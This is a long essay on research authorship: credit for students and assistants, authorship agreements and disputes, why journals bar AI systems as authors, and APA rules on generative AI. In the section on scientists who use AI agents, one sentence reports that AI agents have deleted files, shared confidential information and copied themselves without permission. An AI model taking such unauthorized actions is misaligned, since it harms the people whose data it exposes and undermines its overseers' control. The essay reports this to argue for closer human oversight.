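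Estimates also depend heavily on who defines "undeserved." *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* pools six surveys that gave respondents no criteria, and 26 percent of respondents thought that a coauthor of the paper in question hadn't done enough. Pruschak and Hopp instead asked respondents who had done which tasks on their latest paper and applied the ICMJE criteria themselves. They found at least one undeserving author on 43 percent of the papers and a missing author on only 3 percent. The 3 percent figure is probably too low for research assistants, because an assistant who ran the whole study but never saw a draft would not meet the ICMJE criteria and so would not count as a missing author.

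Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2022), in *Women are credited less in science than men*, started with payroll records so that they could count people whose names were missing from publications. They identified 128,859 people who worked in US university research teams between 2013 and 2016, mainly in the sciences, and checked whether each was ever named on an article or patent.

| Job | Named at least once |
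| --- | --- |
| Faculty | 45.7% |
| Postdoctoral researcher | 25.2% |
| Graduate student | 18.7% |
| Research staff | 8.6% |
| Undergraduate | 2.6% |

We can't tell from payroll records who deserved to be named. Some of the research staff may have done only routine work, and some of the students may have left before there was anything to publish. But in every one of these jobs, women were less likely than men to be named. After Ross and colleagues allowed for job, team and days worked, women were still about 13 percent less likely to be named on any given article. In a separate survey of 2,660 scientists, 43 percent of women and 38 percent of men said someone had excluded them from authorship. In Physics Today's *Women in science face authorship disputes more often than men*, Ludo Waltman of Leiden University, commenting on another survey, noted that such differences tend to be small.

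### Whether pay or close direction weakens a claim

Fine and Kurdek argue that authorship depends on the nature of a person's contribution, whether or not that person was paid. The University of Amsterdam's psychology guidelines include the same principle. Supervisors sometimes feel, however, that a wage is enough recognition for an assistant's work, and Fine and Kurdek expected their position to be controversial.

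It seems right that pay doesn't disqualify a research assistant from authorship. A byline identifies who did the research, and paying someone doesn't change who did it. Professors are also paid for their research, and they are still credited as authors. The same reasoning applies to an assistant who works for course credit.

A professor may hire an assistant purely to recruit volunteers and enter data, tasks that seldom earn authorship by themselves. But the professor then has to keep the assistant to those tasks. If the assistant ends up redesigning the questionnaire, the redesign does not become the professor's work just because the assistant knowingly took a job rather than a place in a collaboration.

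Close direction can affect who earns authorship, because it can change who made the intellectual contribution. Suppose two assistants on the same wage each spend 200 hours coding interviews about loneliness. One applies the professor's list of categories. The other notices that many widowed people describe something the list doesn't cover, and proposes a new category that becomes the paper's main finding. Only the second assistant has a good claim to authorship, although both worked equally hard. Fine and Kurdek would agree, since they count contributions to decisions about the analysis.

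A student can earn authorship even under close supervision. Fine and Kurdek consider the undergraduate an author, though she wrote her thesis under very close supervision. A student's claim depends on whether the supervisor left the student any decisions that shaped the research, and whether the student made them.

In *The person in power told me to*, Goddiksen, Johansen and colleagues (2023) used a scenario to test European PhD students' views of authorship. A technician teaches a PhD student a key method, makes an important adjustment to it, writes part of the methods section and reads the whole manuscript. A secondary supervisor hosts the student for some of the data collection, then comments critically on the manuscript. On a strict reading of the ICMJE criteria, the technician can be an author but the supervisor cannot. Goddiksen and colleagues acknowledge that they biased the scenario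 against the technician by making her a woman without an academic title.

If the technician had written nothing, the result could have been different. Alex Holcombe, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, told Retraction Watch that ICMJE's writing requirement can exclude even "a brilliant engineer" who makes a machine do something new. The APA's manual doesn't require writing, but it lists building apparatus among the lesser tasks. The engineer would have to argue that inventing the new technique was part of designing the experiment.

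### Generous credit and its costs

A supervisor may be tempted to grant authorship when a student's claim is borderline, because an extra name does the supervisor little harm and one publication can help the student win a fellowship or a job. Stony Brook University tells its psychology faculty that it is generally advisable to "facilitate first authorship" for graduate students on projects before the dissertation, because jobs have become more competitive. Generosity may also make the credit more accurate if students ask for less than they deserve, as Costa and Gatz's results suggest.

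Fine and Kurdek nevertheless consider undeserved credit for students an ethical problem. It misrepresents the student's expertise and gives the student an unfair advantage over classmates who haven't published. It can also hurt the student later, when an employer who has seen the publication assigns work the student can't do. Oberlander and Spencer add that each undeserving author dilutes the credit of the people who did the research, and these may include other students.

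These objections also apply to Fine and Kurdek's own relative standard. If an undergraduate becomes third author for work that would have earned a postdoc only an acknowledgment, an employer can't tell from the byline that the team made an allowance. Fine and Kurdek limit this problem by requiring every student author to have made a professional contribution and by expecting more from students as they gain experience. But the allowance still makes the byline less informative, and it is hard to reconcile with a rule that credit must "accurately reflect" contributions.

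Supervisors can instead be generous with opportunities to contribute. The supervisor of the independent honors student could have invited her to help with the revision, and the psychologist and psychiatrist could have asked their master's student to interpret the analyses he had worked on. Stony Brook's advice to facilitate first authorship is consistent with Standard 8.12 if it means offering such opportunities, but not if it means putting a student first regardless of who contributed most.

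### Negotiating with a supervisor

A supervisor may grade a student's work, employ the student as an assistant and write the student's letters of recommendation. Oberlander and Spencer argue that students hesitate to raise authorship because a disagreement about one paper could damage all of these relationships. They reject the psychologist William Shadish's claim that few students dispute who should be first author if everyone discusses authorship openly at the start, since students who don't object may be afraid to.

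In a survey by Goddiksen and colleagues, 28 percent of 1,336 PhD students said they had let a person in power become an author without a significant contribution. These students could choose several reasons. 49 percent said the person had told them to, 48 percent wanted to maintain a good relationship, and only 8 percent feared that they would otherwise not get their degree.

The response rate was about 6 percent, and the phrase "in power" may have led students to think of coercion. Another 22 percent of those who had granted such an authorship said they believed the person deserved it, so some of these supervisors may have been legitimate authors under a broader definition. Even so, a student can hardly negotiate when instructed to add a supervisor as an author. Among students who had published, the practice was about half as common in the social sciences as in medicine.

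Students also negotiate credit poorly because they know less. Partin and Hosseini (2025) observe in *Using the contributor role taxonomy (CRediT) as a tool in resolving authorship disputes* that junior researchers may lack the vocabulary to describe what they did, or may be left out of the discussion. Costa and Gatz found that students credit advisers too generously, which could reflect inexperience as much as fear. Oberlander and Spencer point out, however, that students can undervalue the help they receive in finding a good question or answering reviewers. They also cite research in which faculty and students each worried most about being exploited themselves.

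The timing of authorship decisions makes a large difference. Fine and Kurdek think that faculty and students, especially graduate students, are capable of deciding together what will earn authorship. If the supervisor decides only after the research is finished, the student has done the work without knowing what credit it would earn, and can no longer offer to do more or decline to take part.

### Agreements, department rules and arbitration

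Fine and Kurdek compare an early agreement about authorship to the informed consent that psychologists obtain from clients and research participants. The supervisor explains how authorship works. The supervisor and student then assess what each can do and how much supervision the student will need, and agree on which tasks will earn each place in the byline. Fine and Kurdek don't object to a signed form, but they don't require one. A student who understands the issues may also leave the decision to the supervisor.

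Oberlander and Spencer favor a written proposal for each manuscript that names the first author and coauthors and sets out their roles. They want the whole research team to discuss it, since a private agreement between a professor and one student can surprise everyone else. In *Authorship credit* (2005), a US study of social work educators, most also thought a written agreement before the research begins is helpful.

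The University of New Hampshire's *Case study review* describes what can go wrong when a student's authorship agreement isn't in writing. A graduate student's work on a team study would form a large part of his dissertation, but he and his adviser agreed verbally that his part in the whole study was too small for authorship. The other team members had a written agreement, which, according to the review, the adviser should have amended to record the student's role and what the two had decided.

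A written record would help if someone later forgot or denied the conversation, but it can't correct an inaccurate byline. If the student went on to produce the analysis on which the article depended, clause (b) would entitle him to credit regardless of what he had signed. Fine and Kurdek therefore want collaborators to renegotiate when a project changes direction or reviewers demand substantial new work. A supervisor could also use renegotiation to reduce a student's share of the credit, so both should record why they changed the agreement.

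Department rules can require a conversation about authorship that a student may be afraid to start. At Stony Brook, students and faculty decide on authorship together, beginning before the work starts and continuing until a journal accepts the manuscript. Anyone with questions can go to the area head, the graduate director or the department chair, but these are likely to be the supervisor's colleagues, and one of them may be the supervisor. Under the Amsterdam guidelines, people who feel pressure to add an author should instead go to a confidential adviser for scientific integrity. The guidelines also recommend third-party arbitration if a team can't agree on the order of names.

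In the Belgian survey, respondents whose research settings did not encourage authorship guidelines were more likely to consider the final decisions unfair. This doesn't prove that guidelines make decisions fairer, since departments that already treat people well may be more likely to adopt them. According to UNC Charlotte's *Interdisciplinary study reveals widespread issues with research authorship policies*, only 24 percent of US doctoral universities with high research activity had published an authorship policy, and 16 percent a procedure for resolving disputes.

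No policy will end all authorship disputes. *Resolving authorship disputes by mediation and arbitration* compares authorship agreements to business contracts, which do not eliminate lawsuits. In a related dispute, Carolyn Phinney, a research psychologist at the University of Michigan, sued after her supervisor allegedly used her research in a grant application without permission. A jury ruled in her favor in 1993, and Oberlander and Spencer report that she received $1.6 million in punitive damages. The dispute lasted seven years.

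The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a quicker procedure for research in its own laboratories. The researchers have up to three months to settle a dispute informally, but any of them can start a formal process during that time by emailing the research integrity officer. A neutral fact-finder then examines drafts, laboratory records and emails, and asks each party to fill in two spreadsheets, one showing who performed each of the 14 CRediT roles and the other showing who collected, analyzed and interpreted the data behind every figure. A senior official makes a binding decision, and if the researchers ignore it, the NIH can ask the journal to correct or retract the paper.

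Partin and Hosseini put the caseload at roughly a dozen new conflicts a year, about three-quarters of which end within a few months. Under the procedure, someone who plans a project and then leaves is likely to rank below those who later collect the data, analyze them and write the first draft. Students are especially exposed to this because they are expected to leave when they graduate.

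## The rule that an AI system cannot be an author

Since early 2023, editors at most journals have refused to list AI systems as authors because they hold that an author must be able to answer for the work. A student whom a professor leaves off a paper can argue that she did enough to be an author, but at these journals no amount of contribution qualifies an AI system.

### How journals adopted the rule

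OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and soon afterwards several papers in scientific journals named it as a coauthor. In January 2023, *Nature* announced that it would not accept a large language model as a credited author. Daily Nous' *Norms for Publishing Work Created with AI* quotes the journal's reason, which was that anyone named as an author becomes accountable for the paper, and a tool cannot be held accountable. Researchers could still use the tools if they said so in the paper.

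*Science* was stricter. In a January 26 editorial, its editor, Holden Thorp, ruled out ChatGPT as an author. The journal also banned AI-generated text from its papers and classed violations as scientific misconduct. The next day, in Sentient Syllabus' *Silicone Coauthors*, Boris Steipe objected that AI might help researchers who are not native English speakers. Steipe also thought that editors who simply define authors as human have no arguments left for treating human authorship as special.

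COPE published its position on February 13, 2023, and gave two reasons. AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work," and because they are not legal entities, they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. Authors who use the tools must disclose how they used them and remain fully responsible for what the tools produce. The ICMJE added its own disclosure requirement later that year.

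*The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2025) describes the emerging consensus as a middle course between two extremes. The philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Patrick Lin argued that an AI system can be an author if it contributes substantially to the research, while Thorp opposed any use of AI in preparing manuscripts. Most journals now let researchers use AI if they disclose it, but don't let them list it as an author.

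Purdy found in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* that every policy studied, including those of Elsevier, *JAMA*, *Nature* and *PNAS*, excluded AI authors. The APA's journals have the same rule. In July 2026 the Chinese database CNKI announced that it was removing papers that listed DeepSeek and other models as authors, according to *把AI请下作者栏* (2026), a commentary in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (文汇报).

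### What Section V asks of authors

In January 2026 ICMJE added a section on AI, Section V, to its recommendations, with separate parts for authors, reviewers and editors. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors:

- should not list an AI tool as an author, or cite one as an author;
- are responsible for reviewing anything a tool helped to produce and for making sure it is accurate;
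- are responsible for citing appropriate sources, obtaining permissions and making sure that generated material contains no plagiarism;
- should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose.

If the language model's explanation in the nap study restated a published theory, Section V would require the student to find and cite the psychologist who proposed it. She could not cite the model as the theory's author.

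Reviewers and editors should not upload a manuscript to an AI system that may not keep it confidential, unless the authors explicitly agree.

Section V explains that humans are responsible because AI output can sound authoritative and still be wrong, incomplete or biased. This is a good reason to check the output, but it only weakly supports excluding AI systems from authorship. Human coauthors also make confident mistakes, and the argument would weaken as models became more reliable. Defenders of the exclusion therefore need an argument that does not depend on error rates.

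### The argument from accountability

The main argument has three premises:

1. An author must be accountable for the work.
2. To be accountable, one must be morally responsible for the work or open to sanctions if something is wrong with it.
3. AI systems are neither morally responsible nor open to sanctions.

An AI system therefore cannot be an author, however much it contributed. The argument excludes a model that discovered the main result for the same reason it excludes one that corrected the commas, so better models do not by themselves weaken the argument.

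Some editors want more than premise 2 requires. Douglas Portmore, editor of the philosophy journal *Ethics*, suggests in Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines* that authors must be able to take "both moral and legal responsibility" for a submission. A strict reading of this condition could exclude a 12-year-old who finds and describes a new fossil.

"Accountable" is also ambiguous. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, takes COPE to mean what philosophers call answerability. An answerable author is in a position to assert the paper's conclusions and stand behind them as the product of reliable methods. Being answerable is different from being open to sanctions. The professor in the nap study has a job to lose but cannot explain how the analysis treated the volunteers who dropped out. A retired researcher might be able to explain every line of a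 paper even though no employer or licensing board could punish her.

### Approval and legal status

Another argument for the rule is that an AI system cannot approve a text. Journals usually require every author to consent to publication, and Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argue that only an autonomous moral agent can give valid consent, by making an informed choice based on its own values.

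When Steipe directly asked ChatGPT to be a coauthor, it refused. But when Steipe told it to fill in a table of coauthors with a column for whether each one agreed, it entered "I do." Because the answer changed with the format of the request, it is weak evidence of approval. Steipe suggests that a willing contribution already implies consent, but that would not be enough for a human author, because a research assistant who willingly runs an analysis has not approved what the professor later writes about it.

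The approval argument applies only to journals that require approval. The physicists' guidelines do not make approval a condition of authorship, and a journal could drop that condition for AI systems without changing its view of accountability.

The second argument, from COPE, is that AI systems cannot hold rights or declare interests. This depends on current law, which could change. Resnik and colleagues point out that US corporations have had legal rights for over 130 years. A corporation can own a patent, although it cannot be the inventor, and it can count as the author of a copyrighted work that it hired people to create. If a legislature gave AI systems a similar status, COPE's legal reason would no longer apply. But Resnik and colleagues say that a legal change would not settle the ethical question, and that US authorities and courts have so far refused to grant AI systems copyrights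 or patents.

The practical obstacle is small even under present law, because the human authors could sign the license and disclose that the company that built the model has a stake in the results. If the rule is to exclude AI systems in principle, it must rest on accountability.

### Authors who cannot vouch for the whole paper

When COPE announced its position, Daily Nous reported it under the headline "COPE: AI Tools Aren't Authors. Philosophers: Not So Fast." Jenkins and Lin questioned whether authorship should depend on anything besides contribution. Levy's objection is more damaging because it starts from what journals already allow. He accepts that AI systems are not answerable for papers, but says the same is true of many human authors.

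Levy's main example is medical research with many contributors at many sites. The person who analyzes the data may barely understand the hypothesis, and the person who proposed it may be unable to check the analysis. Often nobody understands both the overall argument and how each part supports it. Researchers in some sciences rely on computer models developed over so many years that nobody can fully reconstruct how they came to work as they do. If every author had to answer for the whole paper, some of the most important research would have no authors.

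The ICMJE could reply that its accountability criterion is less demanding, requiring authors only to ensure that someone properly investigates any question about the work. Levy finds this too weak, because a research coordinator who had no part in the study could do it. That objection fails because an author must meet all the ICMJE criteria, and the coordinator would not have contributed substantially.

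The weak reading causes a different problem for the rule against AI authors. If a reader questioned a figure, an AI research agent might be able to rerun the analysis, find the mistake and draft a correction. Many human coauthors would do less. But the agent cannot promise to do this, and it will receive the question only if its operators pass it on. The ICMJE criterion requires an agreement to be accountable, and the ability to investigate is not enough to meet it.

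Levy sets out three ways to respond:

- **Drop accountability.** Anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution is an author, and some AI systems may already qualify.
- **Enforce accountability for the whole paper.** This excludes AI systems and also many people who are now authors. Those people might receive a lesser status, which Levy calls "authorship-lite."
- **Require accountability only for one's own part.** Most people who are now authors would keep that status, and AI systems would still not qualify.

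Resnik and colleagues cite Levy for the view that authorship should no longer require responsibility. His title suggests that view, but in the paper he leaves the choice open and describes the third option as the least disruptive. It is also the best of the three. It resembles what Kiermer and colleagues propose for large teams, except that they also want at least one author to take responsibility for the whole. A reader then knows whom to ask about each part, and someone still has to make sure the parts fit together.

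*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) also defends a local requirement, "authorial warrant," which is the capacity to understand, justify and defend the claims one contributes. A human can have warrant for one part of a paper. According to the article, a generative model cannot have it for any part, because it cannot understand or defend its claims and is not the kind of agent that can bear responsibility.

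The first reason is the weaker one, so the case against AI authors is safer if it relies on the second. A model can often give a justification that an expert would accept, and Steipe thought as early as 2023 that ChatGPT would generally have no problem defending its part of a paper. It is a hard philosophical question whether a model understands what it is saying, but an editor who only needs a good explanation of a method could get one.

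### The dead, the anonymous and the unpunishable

Steipe tests the accountability requirement against authors who are dead, anonymous or too young to be legally responsible. A university can't discipline a researcher who died before anyone wrote up her experiment, but most scientists would think it wrong to leave her off the list of authors. An author who writes anonymously to escape an authoritarian government may also be impossible to sanction.

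Here is how these authors compare with an AI research agent that did a large part of a study:

| | Contributed substantially? | Approved the text? | Morally responsible for own part? | Open to sanctions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher who died before the write-up | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Anonymous author | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Analyst at one site of a large trial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
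| AI research agent | Yes | No | No, on the usual view | No |

Moral responsibility is the only thing that distinguishes the agent from all three people. The dead researcher could be blamed for her decisions when she made them, and if it emerged that she had invented her data, people would still blame her. Premise 1 therefore holds only if it concerns responsibility for what an author did, rather than availability to answer questions now. The argument cannot rest on the possibility of sanctions, because a journal that excluded AI systems merely because nobody can punish them would have to exclude the dead as well.

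It is unclear what punishing an AI system would mean. A journal could refuse further papers from a particular model, and the model's developer could retrain or withdraw it. Resnik and colleagues compare this to a car's faulty fuel pump, which the owner repairs or replaces but has no reason to blame.

*AICID* (2026) proposes giving each AI author a permanent identifier linked to the human who operates the system. This would help readers trace mistakes, but only the operator would be accountable. Resnik and colleagues also think identifiers could help track whether a particular agent tends to produce a certain kind of error, much like the serial number on an electron microscope. But they note that developers keep updating AI systems, so it may be unclear whether the agent that made a mistake last year is still the same agent, which is mostly not a problem with microscopes.

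### Whether an AI system can be morally responsible

The argument now depends on whether AI systems are morally responsible for what they do. Resnik and colleagues say they are not, and distinguish causal agency from moral agency. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop causes the damage but is not morally responsible for it, because she cannot yet make decisions based on moral principles. Her parent may be responsible for failing to watch her. Resnik and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if the person caused it, is a moral agent and had a relevant duty.

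They take a moral agent to be one that understands its duties and is internally motivated to fulfill them. They accept that AI research agents can behave in line with moral principles, but see too little evidence that the agents understand those principles or care about them. They add that current systems appear to lack several things, including a body, consciousness, self-awareness, a personal history and emotions such as guilt.

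Of the items on that list, guilt and a concern for the truth seem more relevant to whether someone can be blamed for fabricating data. It is hard to see why having a body should matter. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that the question is controversial and that some philosophers use a less demanding standard, under which current AI systems already have a degree of moral agency. So premise 3 is a reasonable judgment about present systems, but journals cannot treat it as an established fact.

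The rule may not hold for future AI systems. Pennock, writing alone in American Scientist (2024), explained "why my chatbot is not (yet) a coauthor" and said that a future AI might deserve the credit. Steipe had asked editors to imagine a model that fully met the accountability requirement. Steipe suggested that anyone who would still refuse to list it as an author is relying on an intuition and using accountability to rationalize it. Pennock and his coauthors can answer this challenge, since they say that AI systems might one day qualify. They add that this possibility gives today's systems no claim to authorship, just as an eight-year-old has no right to vote now even though she will be an adult in ten years.

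Pennock also explains why moral responsibility should matter to authorship in particular. Unlike a novelist, who creates a text, a scientist who signs a paper is mainly vouching for the evidence. Pennock compares the signature to endorsing a check. The signer confirms having verified the protocols, data and calculations, and a researcher who fabricated them is like a forger whose check bounces. The comparison fits a lead author well, but it fits Levy's data analyst only if the analyst vouches for part of the work.

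### Three duties for scientists who use AI agents

The 2026 review by Resnik and colleagues is the fullest recent defense of the rule. It begins with a scientist who assigns a project to an AI research agent and hears back two weeks later. The agent has planned the work, directed other agents and robots, hired a few people for tasks the robots could not do, analyzed the data and drafted a paper. The scientist revises and approves the draft, and tells the agent to submit it. Resnik and colleagues think that current agents have considerable autonomy but still work under human control, and they place three duties on scientists who use these agents.

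The first is to oversee the agent as carefully as a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, expecting mistakes and giving critical feedback throughout the project. Resnik and colleagues note that AI agents have deleted files, shared confidential information and copied themselves without permission. A critic could say that so much supervision defeats the purpose of an agent that works independently. Resnik and colleagues reply that scientists should not sacrifice rigor and accountability for efficiency, though they accept that some kinds of research, such as molecular screening, might become highly automated.

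The second duty is to disclose what the agent did, including whether it designed or carried out experiments, along with details such as the model's name and version.

The third is to be accountable after publication. Scientists should answer questions, share data and code, correct the record and respond to allegations of misconduct. If an agent fabricates data, Resnik and colleagues would hold the human scientist morally responsible. They admit that this is stricter than the usual treatment of supervisors, who are not normally fully responsible for a student's fraud. But a university can discipline a student who invents 12 of the 80 volunteers in a memory study. If an agent invents them, nobody is responsible unless the scientist is.

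This is persuasive about who must retract the paper, but less so about who deserves blame. Suppose the scientist checked the agent's records carefully and the invented volunteers still looked genuine. She should correct the paper immediately, but it would be harsh to treat her as a fraud. US federal rules count reckless fabrication as misconduct even when it is unintentional, and Resnik and colleagues have argued that using AI for research without reviewing its output is reckless. That argument doesn't cover a scientist who did review it. Resnik and colleagues agree that institutions need clearer guidance on where negligence ends and recklessness begins.

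Resnik and colleagues also consider papers that have no eligible author. In the opening example of their review, the agent did nearly all the research. The agent is not allowed to be an author, and the scientist does not qualify either if her revisions were minor, because she did not contribute substantially. Resnik and colleagues would prevent this by requiring people to contribute more from the start. If that has not happened, a person could still contribute by auditing the data, offering another interpretation or reproducing the experiment.

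These would be real contributions, and an independent check could be especially valuable. But a scientist who spends a week auditing a study that an agent designed, ran and wrote up would then be its sole author. Under clause (a) of Standard 8.12, a psychologist in this position could take credit for the audit but not for the design, yet a reader who sees only her name will assume that she did both.

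### Credit for whatever produced the idea

The opposing view, which King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, is that credit should follow causal intellectual contribution, meaning the ideas and decisions that produced the result. In this view, legal responsibility is separate and stays with the human authors. King does not claim that AI systems are responsible agents, and lists moral responsibility among the areas where human scientists are still superior.

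One of the best examples for this view is Adam, a robot scientist that King helped build to study yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. King describes it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through cycles like this. A student who did the same work would have a strong claim to authorship under any of the rules discussed so far.

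The strongest version of the argument combines this example with the hard cases. Readers use a byline to learn where the findings came from, so leaving out the main source misleads them. The APA standard already requires credit to reflect relative contributions "regardless of their relative status." Readers also need someone who can answer for the paper, but that person need not have come up with the ideas. When a journal publishes a paper by a dead researcher and her living colleagues, she receives credit and they answer letters about the paper. A journal could use the same arrangement for an AI system and its human operators.

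BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) argues that a journal needs a guarantor, an identifiable human who vouches for a paper's claims and sources and accepts professional consequences if they are false. Someone who has reviewed, fact-checked and approved a paper written largely by AI could be its guarantor. The article does not propose listing AI systems as authors. But if a guarantor is accountable for the paper, it is less obvious why every author must be too.

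Pennock would credit an AI system the way a film credits its camera equipment. The comparison seems wrong for a system like Adam, because a camera does not decide which scene to shoot next. Resnik and colleagues compare research agents to statistical software and electron microscopes, but they also want authors to disclose whether an agent designed the experiments, which nobody asks about a microscope.

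Contribution alone, however, does not make clear where credit should stop. A language model's hypothesis depends on the engineers who trained it and on the millions of people who wrote its training text. All of them contributed causally, and many contributed intellectually. A human scientist also depends on teachers and books, but other scientists credit the person who proposed the idea and can be asked to defend it. That practice already relies on responsibility. King could reply that the relevant contributor is the system that selected the hypothesis, but would then need to explain why selection matters more than everything that made it possible.

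It is also unclear how an AI system would benefit from credit. A research assistant can miss out on a job for lack of a publication, but a model has no career, so a place in the byline would mostly benefit the company that sells it. This weakens the argument that leaving the AI out is unfair to it, but not the argument that readers need an accurate account of who did the work. Leaving the AI's work uncredited is also still unfair to other scientists, who may lose a promotion to someone whose agent did the work.

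*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts that AI systems cannot be authors, but considers existing authorship models inadequate for research by AI. People who oversee a model, design its prompts or set its constraints may receive no recognizable credit, while others receive too much. The paper proposes tracking how each result came about and using that to divide credit into fractions. King also wants a complete record from the original question to the final claim. Such a record would help establish who or what did the work, but assigning fractions would bring back the arbitrary weights of the authorship scorecards.

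### What each side must concede

Defenders of the rule cannot justify it by saying that AI systems contribute too little. They also have to accept that many human authors can answer only for their own part of a paper, and that some can no longer answer for any of it by the time it appears. Their case therefore depends on moral responsibility, which philosophers disagree about and which future systems might have. They must also accept that a byline that lists only humans can hide where the central idea came from, unless the authors explain it elsewhere in the paper.

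Supporters of credit for contribution have to accept that a reader with a complaint cannot hold a listed AI system responsible. At least one human must still check the paper and answer for it. Journals that listed AI systems would also have to waive the approval requirement for them and mark their names clearly, so that nobody mistook a model for a researcher who had agreed to be accountable. With these exceptions, a byline entry would be close to a prominent disclosure statement.

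The two sides still disagree about the scientist who gives an agent a goal, reads its paper two weeks later and changes a few sentences. Under King's principle, the agent would get most of the credit. Resnik and colleagues would send the scientist back to do more research. The most accurate solution for the paper as it stands would be to name the scientist as guarantor, say that the agent did the research, and list no author. But journals that follow the ICMJE criteria have no category for a guarantor who isn't an author, so the scientist has an incentive to exaggerate her contribution.

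## What the APA says about generative AI

The APA's rules on AI are in three places. Its journals have a policy for everyone who submits a manuscript. APA Style, the association's system for writing and referencing papers, explains how to cite AI tools. The ethics code binds APA members and many licensed psychologists wherever they publish. The current version does not mention AI, but a draft revision does.

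### The policy for APA journals

The APA's Publications and Communications Board sets policy for the association's journals. As McMaster University reproduced the AI policy in October 2025, authors may not name an AI system as an author. If they use a generative model to draft a manuscript, they must also:

- disclose in the methods section how, when and to what extent they used it;
- cite it, using the APA format for software;
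- upload its full output as supplemental material.

The policy covers generative language models. It exempts grammar checkers, citation software and plagiarism detectors.

The human authors are responsible for accuracy, because the APA's manual requires everyone in the byline to accept responsibility for the published work. If a model's output cites a 1998 study of shyness that doesn't exist and the authors leave it in the reference list, they are responsible for the error.

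In Section V, ICMJE asks only for the name of the tool and its purpose. Uploading the full output also lets a reader compare the model's text with the published article and see how much the authors changed. This is easy after one short chat but much harder after a research agent has produced thousands of files. If the authors gave the model interview transcripts, the output might also identify the people they interviewed.

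The disclosure rule also has a gap, because it applies to AI used "in the drafting of a manuscript." Read literally, it covers a psychologist who asks a model to rewrite a paragraph, but not one who lets a model choose and run the whole analysis and then writes every sentence herself. Most editors would expect her to report the model's role anyway, since a methods section should explain how the authors analyzed their data. The psychology department at Stony Brook University (2025) quotes the APA's rule and adds broader sample disclosures of its own, which include using AI to write or debug analysis code and to create the texts that participants read in an experiment. The department also tells authors to be ready to supply their prompts.

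### Why a reference can name OpenAI as the author

Since 2023, APA Style has treated citing AI and crediting it as an author as separate questions. In an APA Style blog post that April, McAdoo (2023) wrote about citing ChatGPT but left questions about byline credit to the editors of the APA's journals.

APA Style revised its advice on citing generative AI on September 9, 2025. According to VŠE Library's *Update to GenAI citation rules according to APA*, writers can now cite a specific chat as well as a tool in general, and they no longer have to name the model. The new guidance also covers AI built into other software and treats the organization that developed the tool as the author.

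APA Style's *AI references* begins the entry for Gemini 3 Flash with "Google. (2025)." The date is the year of the tool's latest update. *AI references* tells writers who don't know the year to "ask the AI," which is odd advice because models can be wrong about their own versions.

An APA journal may list OpenAI as the author in a reference, although it would refuse to list ChatGPT in the byline, because "author" means something different in each place. In a reference, the author is whoever produced the source, often a company or government department, and the name helps readers find it. In a byline, an author is someone who did part of the research and accepts responsibility for the article. A psychologist who cites a World Health Organization report does not make the organization a coauthor. Likewise, citing ChatGPT gives OpenAI no credit for the article and no duty to correct it. The reference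 also names the company as author rather than the model, which fits ICMJE's instruction not to cite an AI tool as an author.

The format can still mislead, because a reader who sees "(OpenAI, 2025)" after a claim about naps and memory may think that the company holds that view. The World Health Organization has usually reviewed its reports and stands behind them, but nobody at OpenAI has reviewed what ChatGPT told one user. The reference shows only where the words came from, so the psychologist still needs evidence that the claim is true.

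According to Augusta University's summary of APA Style, writers need no reference for AI they use as a search tool, or for AI inside common software such as Grammarly or Microsoft Word with Copilot. The software exemption is hard to reconcile with the journal policy. A psychologist who has Copilot draft a paragraph in Word has used a generative model to draft a manuscript, just as if she had pasted the paragraph from a chat window. Oklahoma State University's *AI in Academic Research and Writing* (2025), which summarizes the same guidance, tells writers to first check the rules of whoever will evaluate their work. An author submitting to an APA journal should therefore follow the journal policy and disclose that Copilot drafted the paragraph.

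### Objections to the policy

The preprint *Misleading AI guidance in psychological publishing* criticizes the AI policies of the APA, the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science. It accepts the policies' aims, which include preventing fabrication and keeping humans accountable, but argues that they rely on oversimplified claims about language models, many of which are true only when the models are run in particular ways. It finds mismatches between these claims and the resulting rules in six areas: what models can do, how the policies classify uses, which uses they prohibit, confidentiality, disclosure and attribution.

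The usual reason for telling reviewers not to paste a manuscript into a chatbot is that the company running it might keep the text. A model that runs entirely on the reviewer's own computer doesn't send the text to anyone, so a ban on all AI systems covers cases where that reason doesn't apply. ICMJE's rule is better in this respect because it covers only systems that might not keep a manuscript confidential.

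The preprint also questions the distinction between "assistive" and "generative" uses. Suppose a psychologist writes a clumsy paragraph and asks a language model to correct the grammar. The model generates every word of the new version, but the ideas are still hers. The policies differ on whether authors must disclose routine copyediting, so she might have to mention it in one psychology journal and not in another.

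The preprint proposes that journals ask two questions about any use of AI: how much it materially contributed to the scientific record, and how much it put confidential information at risk. The answers lead to four editorial stances. These examples show how different the uses can be:

| | Low confidentiality risk | High confidentiality risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Small contribution** | Correcting the grammar of one's own introduction | Pasting someone's unpublished manuscript into a public chatbot to polish a review of it |
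| **Large contribution** | Choosing and running the analysis of a public dataset | Having a commercial model interpret therapy transcripts |

Whether a model's contribution was material is a better basis for disclosure than whether it helped with drafting. Readers need to know that a model chose the analysis much more than they need to know that it corrected punctuation. But authors would have to judge for themselves whether a contribution was material, and those who would rather not mention the model would have a reason to decide that it wasn't. The APA's present rule is cruder but leaves authors less discretion. Nobody had replied to the preprint on Sciety, a website where researchers discuss such papers.

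The ban on AI authors depends on who can be accountable, so the objections about what models can do and how people run them do little to weaken it.

### When a model does a student's share of the work

Psychologists bound by Standard 8.12 must follow it even if a journal has no AI policy. Clause (b) divides credit among the "individuals involved," which clearly means people, so a language model gets no authorship under it. The sentence on minor contributions doesn't mention individuals, so it arguably calls for a footnote about a model's help too.

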